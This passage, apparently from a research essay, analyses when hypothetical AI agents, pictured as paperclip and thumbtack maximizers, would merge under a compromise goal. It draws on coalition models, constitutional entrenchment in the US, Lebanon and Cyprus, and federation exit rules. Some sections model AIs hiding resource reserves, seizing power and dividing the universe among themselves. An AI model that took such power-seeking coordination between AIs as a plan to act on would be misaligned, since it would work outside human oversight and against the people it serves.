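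Distrust can also protect larger groups. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, give the example of four members with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The strongest can't beat the other three together, whose combined power is 21. If it helped to remove any one of them, it could then remove the rest, so nobody will plot with it. The other three could remove the strongest, but then the member with 11 would outweigh the remaining two, who have 10 together, and remove them too. The two weakest therefore won't join, and all four members stay in the group.

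This balance can be delicate. If the weakest member's power grows from 3 to 5, it and the member with 7 can together outmatch the member with 11. The three smaller members then no longer have to fear one another, so they can safely oust the member with 20. Growth in the smallest faction of a merged agent could upset it in the same way, even if the strongest faction and the founding agreement hadn't changed.

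When members have nearly equal power and a majority decides, Acemoglu and colleagues found that only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. A group of seven lasts because a majority needs at least four members, and no group of four, five or six would last. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier version of this work, predicted that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Gordon Tullock, an economist who wrote on autocracy, had expected plots to continue until one man remained. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss his view as the usual account.

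Polborn and Polborn come closer to Tullock. They drop the assumption that the stronger side always wins. In their model, an attacker with power a beats a defender with power d with probability

aᵏ / (aᵏ + dᵏ)

where a larger k makes strength more decisive. Suppose three factions each have about a third of the power, and k is 2. Two of them attack the third with twice its power, and they win with probability 4/5. They then fight each other on nearly equal terms, so each has about a 40% chance of ending up with everything. Keeping the peace would give each a third. The attack pays although both partners know that they will turn on each other afterwards.

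Most three-way divisions of power are unstable in this model. A division is stable only if there are large differences in power between all three members and the contest is neither too predictable nor too random. The paper compares this with Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus, who shared power in Rome. Octavian removed Lepidus, who had the smallest power base, while Antony stood by, and then defeated Antony.

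Villages seem to face the same pressure towards smaller groups, even without fighting. According to *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, if villagers could form insurance groups freely, the groups that held together would be much smaller than a typical village. The smallest-change model also fits the data better when it allows for this.

AI factions might be able to make binding promises, which junta members can't. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the third member survives because the other two couldn't trust each other after removing it. Two factions that could build a joint successor by Dai's method wouldn't have that problem. Polborn and Polborn mention work on a cruder way to win a partner's trust, in which a member destroys some of its own power before joining an alliance. If three factions each had a third of the resources, any two could merge permanently, oust the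 third and have half each. So founders who could merge securely but chose to keep three factions would also have to stop any two of them from merging later.

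## What do constitutions show about fixing a founding bargain?

A country's founders often have to strike a bargain between groups that don't trust each other. They often try to make parts of it permanent through entrenchment, which means making a term especially hard or impossible to amend. Since no AIs have merged, these attempts are the closest thing to evidence about founders who try to hold a compromise in place after they are gone.

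The usual defence of entrenchment borrows a story from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Similarly, a people that expects to panic or grow greedy could put some laws beyond its own power to change. The political theorist Jon Elster once thought such self-binding was the essence of making a constitution. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2000) credits his change of mind to a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves ..." Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He noted that Ulysses constrained his crew as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

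Seip's remark fits the founders of a merger fairly well. B wants the weight on thumbtacks entrenched because it fears that A's side will later want to lower it, and B accepts a limit on its own side in exchange.

*Ulysses Rebound* describes two standard objections to the idea of constitutional self-binding. The "non-bindingness problem" is that people who make a rule to bind themselves can usually undo it. The "binding-others problem" is that the rule mostly restricts people who never agreed to it.

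### Slavery and the Senate in the United States

An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs approval from two thirds of both houses of Congress and then from three quarters of the states. In 1787 the framers protected two subjects from amendment by this procedure.

One bargain the U.S. Constitution shielded from amendment was over the slave trade. Until 1808, Congress could not ban the import of slaves, and no amendment could change that clause or a related limit on taxes. John Rutledge of South Carolina had insisted on this protection. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* recounts that he refused to let states with no interest in slavery alter the terms about it, so he was plainly binding others. The clause lasted as long as promised, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. Before that deadline, South Carolina, which had closed its own slave trade,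 reopened it in 1803 and brought in tens of thousands of people.

The other protected subject was the Senate, where every state has two votes regardless of size. Roger Sherman of Connecticut feared that three quarters of the states might join to abolish the small ones or take away their equality. The framers therefore ruled out any amendment that deprives a state of its equal vote without its consent. This protection has no end date, and it remains in force even though the population gap between the largest and smallest states has grown. In the 1790 census, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. In 2020, California had almost 70 times as many as Wyoming.

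Scholars have discussed how a determined majority might get round the protection in two steps, with one amendment to delete it and a second to change the votes. Constitution Annotated's *Amending the Constitution* (2022), an official commentary, argues that this would still violate the plain language of the article. A merged agent whose weights are part of its goal would refuse even the first step, because it would judge that step by where it leads.

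The three-fifths rule had less protection. It gave the slave states extra seats in the House of Representatives by including three fifths of their slaves in the population count. An ordinary amendment could change it, but none did until after the Civil War, when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and the Fourteenth replaced the rule.

Congress had tried to head off that war with one more entrenched term. The Corwin Amendment of 1861 would have barred any later amendment that let Congress interfere with slavery inside a state. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020), it passed the House by 133 to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly the two thirds required. But the offer of permanence did little to keep Southern states that had already decided to leave. Eleven had seceded by that summer, and too few states ever ratified the amendment. It would have been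 the Thirteenth Amendment, but the one ratified under that number in 1865 ended slavery.

### Lebanon: shares tied to an old census

In 1943, as Lebanon became independent, its Christian and Muslim leaders agreed on how to share power. Under the unwritten National Pact, the Christians gave up French protection and the Muslims gave up the hope of union with Syria. The two sides also confirmed a ratio of six Christians to five Muslims, based on a 1932 census. The Library of Congress' *The National Pact* describes the arrangement as an interim measure. The leaders hoped that each religion's share would matter less as national feeling grew.

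Updating the ratio would have required a new census, which the government deliberately avoided. According to the Library of Congress, Christians feared that they would lose their position if people were counted. An official estimate for 1956 still gave Christians 54% of the population, but it relied on a welfare programme that tended to miss Muslims far from Beirut. A 1986 estimate by the US Central Intelligence Agency gave Christians 24% and Muslims and Druze 75%. That was also a guess, but there is little doubt that the Christian share fell.

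Civil war broke out in Lebanon in 1975, partly because nobody had adjusted the parliamentary seats to the population, according to Arab News' *Taif's peace pact for Lebanon*. Members of the Lebanese parliament agreed on new terms at Taif in Saudi Arabia in 1989. Christians and Muslims would have equal numbers of seats, and executive power would rest with the cabinet instead of the president, who is by custom a Maronite Christian. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord* dates the constitutional changes to 1990.

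In seats alone, the war reduced the Christian share from 54.5% to 50%. The leaders could have had nearly the same deal much earlier. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organization, notes that they had largely negotiated these changes in 1976. It also says that Syria, Israel and the United States influenced the conflict, so the outdated ratio doesn't fully explain the war.

The new shares are again supposed to be temporary. Under the text reproduced in UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024), the equal split applies "until" parliament passes an election law without religious quotas. The text makes abolishing such quotas a national objective, to be reached through a phased plan with no deadline. Lebanon still used the equal split in its 2022 election, and the members of parliament who would have to end it were elected under it.

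### Cyprus: shares that one side never accepted

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, its constitution gave the Turkish Cypriot minority much more than its share of the population. The figures come from the Library of Congress' *1960 Constitution* and, for ministers and seats, from CyprusNet:

| | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 77% | 18.3% |
| Ministers | 7 | 3 |
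| Seats in parliament | 35 | 15 |
| Civil service | 70% | 30% |
| Army | 60% | 40% |

The founders also made 48 articles "basic", which means that no procedure can amend them.

By 1963 the two sides were deadlocked over budgets, taxes and the running of the towns, according to the Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question*. On 30 November the Greek Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed a set of changes. The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *The Constitution* points out that some of these, such as ending the right of veto, would have altered unamendable articles. The Turkish Cypriots refused. According to UNFICYP, the UN peacekeeping force on the island, they held that the republic rested on two communities, not on a majority and a minority. The constitutional order had lasted three years and four months when fighting began on 21 December. The Turkish Cypriots left the government, and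 the two sides still dispute who was responsible.

The text, however, is still in force. A recent edition on Legislationline, a database of national laws, lists the same 48 basic articles. Parliament amends the others without any Turkish Cypriot members, citing the "law of necessity". Entrenchment preserved the wording of the bargain long after the two communities stopped carrying it out.

Cyprus's constitution broke down after three years, too soon for the balance of population to have changed much, so it failed for other reasons. Many Greek Cypriots saw the settlement as imposed from outside and therefore illegitimate, according to the Library of Congress' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*. Papastylianos, in *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, accepts that this view and the constitution's design played a part, but adds that officials' ideas of their own roles contributed to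 the paralysis.

### How long do constitutions last?

Three countries can't show what usually happens. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traces 792 constitutions from 1789 to 2006, covering almost every independent state. It counts a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. By that standard, 192 were still in force.

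Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he calculated that most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then.

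The 2007 study linked several features of a constitution with survival:

- *Inclusion.* Approval by a referendum or an elected convention went with longer life in democracies, but not in dictatorships.
- *Detail.* Longer texts lasted somewhat longer than short ones, although Elkins and his colleagues had expected the opposite.
- *Ease of amendment.* A constitution that was easier than average to amend (by one standard deviation) had a 70% chance of reaching 50. One that was harder to amend by the same margin had a 13% chance.
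- *Review by courts.* Where judges could interpret the constitution and strike down laws, the risk of its ending in any year was about 43% lower.

Ethnic division, by contrast, raised the estimated risk, which was nearly twice as high in a country where any two people would belong to different ethnic groups as in a country with only one group.

The result on amendment seems to count strongly against entrenchment. *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, by Ginsburg and Melton, argues that people who can't adjust a constitution will end up replacing it, which is plausible. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 banned all amendments until 1838, and the country replaced it in 1831.

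But the study compares countries that differ in many ways, and a country with little internal conflict may find it easier both to amend its constitution and to keep it. The study also measures how long a constitution lasts, while a founder cares how long particular terms last. South Korea has completely rewritten its constitution through its own amendment procedure, which counts as amendment rather than replacement under the study's definition. If B had merged under rules that flexible, the agreement might last for centuries and B's weight might still disappear in the first decade. However, amendments usually change less than replacements do. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, against 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement.

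The US Constitution is the oldest, but it doesn't fit the model because it scores poorly on inclusion, detail and flexibility. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, who was smoking at 118 and lived to 122. Ginsburg and Melton rate it below Norway's constitution of 1814, the second oldest, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Only 14 of about 900 constitutions have reached 100, so the US Constitution's survival may owe more to luck and circumstances than to its design.

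### Do fixed shares fail when one side grows stronger?

Lebanon suggests that a fixed bargain comes under strain when the relative size of the sides changes. The population shifted, the ratio of seats stayed fixed, and the side that had grown wanted more. The last section's model of agreements that a side can leave would predict something similar, since one faction's prospects outside the agreement had improved. The three-fifths rule is a looser match. The free states had grown faster than the slave states, but the Civil War was about slavery itself rather than the formula for seats.

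Cyprus doesn't fit the idea, and the Senate contradicts it. These cases are also famous, and bargains that collapse into war become famous more easily than bargains that hold. Nobody has studied a random sample of fixed shares the way Elkins and colleagues studied whole constitutions.

The Senate may have lasted because it is only half of a bargain. Seats in the House follow population, which the country recounts every ten years, so California gets 52 seats to Wyoming's one. That makes the equal votes in the Senate easier for large states to accept, and those states also have no better alternative. Lebanon had a fixed ratio with no part that adjusted, and its government avoided counting the population.

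A merger could copy the American arrangement. B would get a guaranteed minimum, say a tenth of all output as thumbtacks, and the agent would divide the rest using a formula that it recalculates as resources change. A would lose little to the guarantee when the total is small, and the formula would stop A from taking nearly all the growth.

### Who has to obey?

A court can enforce a business contract, but Elkins and colleagues stress that a constitution has no outside guarantor, so it lasts only if enough people are willing to defend it against a ruler who breaks it. Each of them would rather leave the risk to others. A written text makes it easier for them to act together because everyone can see what counts as a violation.

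Ulysses' crew had the same kind of power over his plan, because he would stay tied up only as long as they trusted the order he gave beforehand. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave that order or the one shouting at them from the mast.

If a merged agent has a single goal, the compromise's weights on each party's goals are part of what it wants, so no one needs to hold it to them. This removes most of the problem that nothing forces the parties to keep a founding bargain. It also removes what Elkins and colleagues identify as the most common cause of constitutional failure, leaders who want more power than the constitution allows. The typical constitution's life of nineteen years is therefore almost no guide to how long such an agent's compromise would last.

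If the merged agent still contains factions, however, the agreement governs them as a constitution governs rival communities. The Lebanese and Cypriot cases then apply fairly directly, though AI factions might be able to check each other's promises in ways that people can't.

How firmly the bargain binds a successor agent depends on how the successor gets its goal. A successor that receives an exact copy is bound in the same way as its predecessor. One trained from examples is more like a new generation of citizens, who inherit a founding text but may not care about it. Cyprus's constitution still contains articles that nobody applies, and a merged agent's agreement could similarly remain stored while later agents act on something else.

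Even a perfectly obedient agent could be bound by obsolete terms. Germany's 1871 constitution spent 11 of its 78 articles on railways and telegraphs. If founders fix actions in that much detail, the agent may have to follow instructions that no longer serve either of them. Human constitutions partly avoid this because judges reinterpret them, and the study links that power with constitutions that last longer. In a merged agent, reinterpretation would reopen the question of what counts as a thumbtack.

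An agent that obeys its founding bargain would also preserve the bargain's mistakes. The three-fifths rule ended because people stopped accepting it, and the country was better for that. An agent with the Corwin Amendment as a goal would have gone on protecting slavery indefinitely, with no citizens to object. Founders who are sure of the weights in their bargain may want that permanence, but those who think they may have made a mistake should be more careful about asking for it.

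### Four ways to write the clause

The precedents suggest four kinds of clause for the founders' weights:

| Clause | Human precedent | What it needs in a merged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent weights | The basic articles in Cyprus | Good weights from the start |
| Expiry date | The slave-trade clause | A stated goal for the time after the date |
| Scheduled review | US House seats after each census | A measurement that neither side can block, and a rule for failed talks |
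| Amendment by consent of all sides | Equal votes in the Senate | Someone, or some test, to give each side's consent |

*Permanent weights* suit founders who foresaw the range of possible outcomes and bargained with it in mind. They offer no remedy for unforeseen growth, and among factions they make a fight more likely when one side becomes much stronger.

*An expiry date* worked for the slave trade clause, partly because everyone knew what would follow it. But it gives a faction that will lose power a reason to rush. Suppose the agent has 100 tonnes of ore, and A's faction controls 60% of it before the date and 40% of whatever is left afterwards. If they use half the ore in each period, A's side gets 50 tonnes. If they use it all before the date, A's side gets 60, so A's faction will press to use it early. An agent with one goal avoids this rush because its goal already covers both periods.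 Suppose its utility function values the logarithm of the amount of each product made in each period, weighting paperclips and thumbtacks 60-40 before the date and 40-60 after it. It will use half the ore in each period, making 30 tonnes of paperclips and 20 of thumbtacks in the first, then 20 and 30 in the second.

*A scheduled review* depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose factions A and B split a fixed output 60-40 and agree to review the split every thousand years. If the old terms continue when they disagree, A will refuse to give up any of its 60. If the split falls back to 50-50 instead, B will refuse to accept less than 50. When there is only a fixed amount to divide, a review by agreement always ends at the fallback, so the founders decide the outcome when they choose the fallback. Lebanon had no census and no deadline, and its shares stayed the same until there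 was a war. US House seats move because a formula reallocates them after every census. The founders of a merger could do the same by writing the formula into the agent's goal, as with any planned weight change.

*Consent of all sides* gives a founder the firmest protection, but it becomes harder to use as the number of founders grows. Before 1787 the United States operated under the Articles of Confederation, which required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment. Proposals to let Congress collect import duties failed, and Charles Pinckney of South Carolina complained that measures supported by eleven or twelve states had failed. If each state independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a good proposal, all thirteen will agree only 25% of the time (0.9¹³). If only three quarters of them, or ten states, had to agree, the proposal would pass about 97% of the time. Two founders would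 both agree 81% of the time, so the rule is much less of an obstacle for a merger of two. The American states eventually ignored the unanimity rule, and their new constitution needed only nine states to take effect.

After a full merger, the founders can no longer consent to changes, but the agent could apply Miller and colleagues' test and accept a change only if it is good by both original goals. This seems the safest of the four for two founders who want ordinary, well-defined things. It allows changes that help both, such as swapping the ore fields after a discovery, and blocks any change that takes from one to give to the other. It would also block the change B would want after an unforeseen boom, so B should also ask for the guaranteed minimum at the start.

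## Would agents refuse to merge because they expect the compromise to fail?

An agent deciding whether to merge can estimate how likely the compromise is to fail later and what it would have left if that happened, then compare merging with staying separate. It may refuse even if it likes the design, because it doubts that the design will last. Dai's two AIs with the alien safe also looked ahead and refused to merge, but they expected the merged agent to work exactly as designed.

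### How much risk is too much?

Suppose founders A and B would each get 40 units by staying apart and 50 by merging. With probability q, the compromise later collapses and all 100 units go to one side's goal. The largest q that B should accept depends on which side can lose and on B's attitude to risk.

| B's situation | What B expects from merging | When merging pays |
|---|---|---|
| Only B can lose, and B values every unit equally | 50 × (1 − q) | q is below 0.2 |
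| Either side is equally likely to take everything, and B values every unit equally | 50 × (1 − q) + ½ × 100 × q = 50 | For any q |
| Either side is equally likely to take everything, and B's utility is the square root of its units | 7.07 × (1 − q) + ½ × 10 × q = 7.07 − 2.07q | q is below about 0.36 |

In the middle row, a collapse is a fair coin toss for 100 units, which is worth 50 on average, the same as the compromise. Two founders that value every unit equally would therefore have no reason to fear random copying errors, though a steady bias towards A would put B in the first row. In the last row, staying apart is worth √40, or 6.32, and B dislikes the toss because losing 50 units hurts more than gaining 50 helps. If B is this cautious and is also the only side that can lose, the highest chance of collapse it would accept falls to about 0.11.

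A founder in the first row can ask for better terms instead of refusing. At q = 0.3, an even split is worth only 35 to B. But if B gets 58 units for as long as the compromise lasts, it expects 40.6 and A expects 59.4, so both do better than they would apart. Better terms can work until q reaches 0.6, when even all 100 units would be worth only 40 to B. Fear of collapse might therefore change the terms of a merger more often than it prevents one.

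That assumes A and B agree about q. If A knows that the new agent leans towards paperclips and B only suspects it, B can't tell whether 58 is fair. In *Optimal secession rules*, Bordignon and Brusco studied a similar problem in federations of countries. They found that private information among members makes a federation harder to hold together and may lead to a war over secession.

Two further details can move the limits:

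- *Waste.* If the sides fight and the winner ends up with only 60 units, the toss is worth 30 on average. The founder in the middle row then has a limit too, at q = 0.5.
- *Timing.* If the collapse would come after B had already received half the value it expected from the merger, B's limit in the first row doubles to 0.4. A founder with a discount factor of 0.5 gets 99.9% of the value of a steady income in the first ten periods, so it can almost ignore a later collapse. With a factor of 0.99, it gets only about 10% by then. The prospect of slow drift should therefore deter patient founders most.

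### Merge fully, or keep some power?

Ngo expects founders to keep some power despite the clashes, much as countries put up with the inefficiency of democratic competition because they wouldn't trust a single ruler. In the first row of the table, suppose that clashes between factions would waste 10 of the 100 units but cut q from 0.3 to 0.05. B would expect 0.95 × 45 = 42.75 from a merger with factions and 35 from a full merger, so it would agree only to the first. B would prefer the full merger if that merger's q were below about 0.145.

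Dai expected one check of the new agent to take fewer resources than policing a treaty forever. If policing takes 1 unit of resources per period, the discounted total is 100 units for a founder with a discount factor of 0.99, far more than a single check that takes 20. But the agent's successors would need checking too. If each check takes 20 units and checks are needed more often than about every 22 periods, policing the treaty takes fewer resources.

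Ngo and Dai could each be right about different founders. If founders can verify what they build, q is low and their decision depends on the savings. If they can't, they have little basis for estimating q and good reason to keep something out of the merger.

### Staying apart is risky too

Separate agents also change, so the 40 units from staying apart are not guaranteed. The table treats them as if they were, and critics of merger can easily do the same. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that its author calls highly speculative, considers a future with many AIs of roughly equal power. Those that put everything into expansion would outgrow those that also pursue other goals. Even without that pressure, the AIs' values could drift as they reflected and learned from one another. The essay is about AIs that start out friendly to humans, but a thumbtack maximizer would face the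 same pressures.

Small differences in growth would be enough to upset a treaty between equals. If agent A puts everything into growth and expands by 1% a year, while agent B spends some of its resources on making thumbtacks and expands by 0.9%, A will be about 2.7 times as large as B after a thousand years. A then has much less reason to respect the treaty. Similarly, one explanation of long civil wars is that a rebel region may turn down an offer of autonomy because it expects the government to withdraw the offer once the government is stronger.

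Let r be the chance that B loses everything even though it stayed apart. In the first row, merging now pays as long as

50 × (1 − q) > 40 × (1 − r)

which puts B's limit for q at 0.2 + 0.8r. If r is 0.25, B should accept a merger with up to a 40% chance of collapse. If r equals q, merging always pays. So showing that a merged agent would probably drift isn't enough to show that founders should refuse to merge.

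Still, B may have more ways to recover if it stays separate. It can notice that A has changed, rearm and look for allies, but it can't do any of this once it has shut down. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* roughly models this with multiplayer strategy games. When one player pulls ahead, the others combine against it, and after many rounds the players often settle into two nearly balanced blocs. The essay argues that such a balance among AIs could last indefinitely, even through random shocks, if no AI gains a decisive early lead. That would make r small. Games are weak evidence, since most players care only about winning, and an alliance can protect B's territory without protecting its goals from drift. But if A and B merged while other strong agents remained, the merged agent might become the leader that the others combine against.

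### Arrangements short of a full merger

Founders who think q is too high can choose something between a full merger and none.

In a partial merger, each founder could keep a quarter of its resources and pool the rest. If a founder's own quarter yields 10 units and the pool yields 75, each expects 47.5 units while the compromise lasts, and the loser of a collapse still has 10. For the cautious founder in the last row, this raises the limit for q from about 0.36 to about 0.81, but yields 2.5 fewer units than a full merger that lasts. Partial merger doesn't help the founder in the first row. When B values all units equally, the limit stays at 0.2 however much it keeps, because the units it holds back are safe but yield less.

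Founders could also merge a single function, such as enforcement. In the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design a third AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between them. This would stop either side from breaking the treaty as long as the enforcer's own goals don't drift, though each side's goals could still change.

*Staged merger.* The founders could hand over their resources in ten steps and watch how the new agent behaves. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault, and that each step would expose a fault half the time. After three steps without trouble, the chance of a fault is

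(0.2 × 0.125) / (0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8) ≈ 3%

with only 30% of their resources at stake. Human parents do something similar when they raise a child together and hand over most of what they own as late as possible. But some things, such as a privilege granted by an outsider, can't be transferred in tenths. Trials also can't expose a fault that appears only when the agent controls nearly everything, or one that a successor introduces centuries later.

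If the agents divide territory and each rules its own region, they have no shared weights to dispute, and a change in A's goals doesn't harm B unless A attacks. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* suggests that AIs in a stalemate could divide the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. It also argues that war over long distances in space mostly favours the defender, so an AI that had settled a remote region long enough would be very hard to dislodge. The agreement would then have to hold only until both had settled. However, the essay estimates that settling distant galaxies would take thousands or even millions of years, and a stronger AI on Earth could use that time to block its rival's probes. The two sides would also lose the gains from specializing, as A and B would in the ore fields, unless they kept trading.

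A founder may fear unforeseen situations more than betrayal. If such situations account for 0.15 of a total risk of 0.25, replacing weights with a procedure that covers new situations could bring q down to 0.10, well inside B's limit in the first row. The procedure would not reduce the remaining risk if that comes from one faction growing strong enough to ignore the procedure.

*Insurance for the losing side.* The cautious founder needs surprisingly little of this. If the loser of a collapse is sure to keep 10 of the 100 units, the toss is worth

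(√90 + √10) / 2 = 6.32

which is exactly the value of staying apart. Merging then pays however likely the collapse is, short of certainty. But a side that has just taken everything has no reason to pay out afterwards, so the 10 units would have to sit where the winner can't reach them. In practice that probably means a trusted outsider or a reserve that each founder keeps for itself.

### Can the fear prove itself right?

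A reserve that protects B if the merger fails also makes it easier for B to leave. Suppose each founder privately decides whether to hand over everything or to hide a reserve:

| | B hands over everything | B hides a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| **A hands over everything** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 45 |
| **A hides a reserve** | A 45, B 20 | A 42, B 42 |

A does best by handing over everything if it expects B to do so, and by hiding a reserve if it expects B to hide one. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so two founders with no wish to cheat could end up with 42 each because each doubted the other. With these numbers, A should hand over everything only if it is at least 81% sure that B will. Secure joint construction can make each transfer conditional on the other, but it can't reveal a hidden reserve.

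Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a written right to leave does similar harm to a federation. Chen and Ordeshook (1994) noted that people credited such a provision with hastening the end of the Soviet Union, because it encouraged the Baltic republics to resist Moscow. They asked how a clause could have that effect. If a member leaves whenever leaving benefits it, the clause matters only if it changes what that member expects the others to do. They concluded that constitutions should ban exit, so that everyone expects everyone else to stay. That conclusion assumes that the union is always worth keeping, and a founder worried about collapse can't be sure of that.

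According to Bordignon and Brusco, exit rules are useful if a federation breaks down, but they can make a breakdown more likely, and they remove any benefit members get from the federation seeming permanent. Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), however, argue that when members are very unequal, a right to secede can help enforce the bargain and lead every member to agree to a union that some would otherwise refuse to join.

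Both effects appear if we give B an exit right in the first row of the table. Suppose that the right leaves B with 35 units after a collapse instead of nothing, but adds 20 percentage points to the chance of one:

| Chance of collapse without the right | B expects without the right | B expects with the right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.5 | 43.25 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 46.25 |

The exit right makes the merger possible when B is already worried, though it also makes a break-up more likely. If B has little to fear, the right does more harm than good, so founders who put one into every merger as a precaution would make the safest mergers worse.

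B could ask for a veto instead. Huysmans's *Heterogeneity, Vetoes and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems* models how members who think ahead choose an exit right. Without a veto, members that differ from the rest may fear policies that would end their benefit from the union. When A brought three quarters of each ore field to the merger, a veto over all production let B move the agreed outcome from (6⅔, 4) to (6, 6). But a right to leave with its own quarter gives B only the 2 billion thumbtacks it could make alone, so a new Nash bargain ends at (6⅔, 4) again. A should therefore be much more willing to grant an exit right than a veto.

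The founders can also charge a fee for leaving. Suppose B's faction gets 50 units inside and an outsider offers it 55. B would gain 5 by leaving, but A's side would fall from 50 to 40. With an exit fee of 10, paid to A's side, B would stay if offered 55 but leave if offered 70, when its gain of 20 would exceed A's loss of 10. *Making exit costly but efficient* shows that penalties that adjust to circumstances in this way can lead members to leave only when leaving is worthwhile overall. Even a fixed penalty can help by preventing a war. The study's predictions held for the break-up of Yugoslavia and for every federation its authors knew of with an exit clause. This support is encouraging but limited, because few federations have had such clauses. The factions of a merged agent would also need a way to collect the fee from a side that was already leaving, perhaps by setting it aside at the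 founding.

Fear that a compromise will fail can cause it to fail mainly in mergers that keep factions, because a faction may leave if it expects another to. An agent with a single goal has no factions. If its founders fear that the goal will drift, they have reason to build better checks and keep a well-protected record of the founding goal, which make drift less likely.
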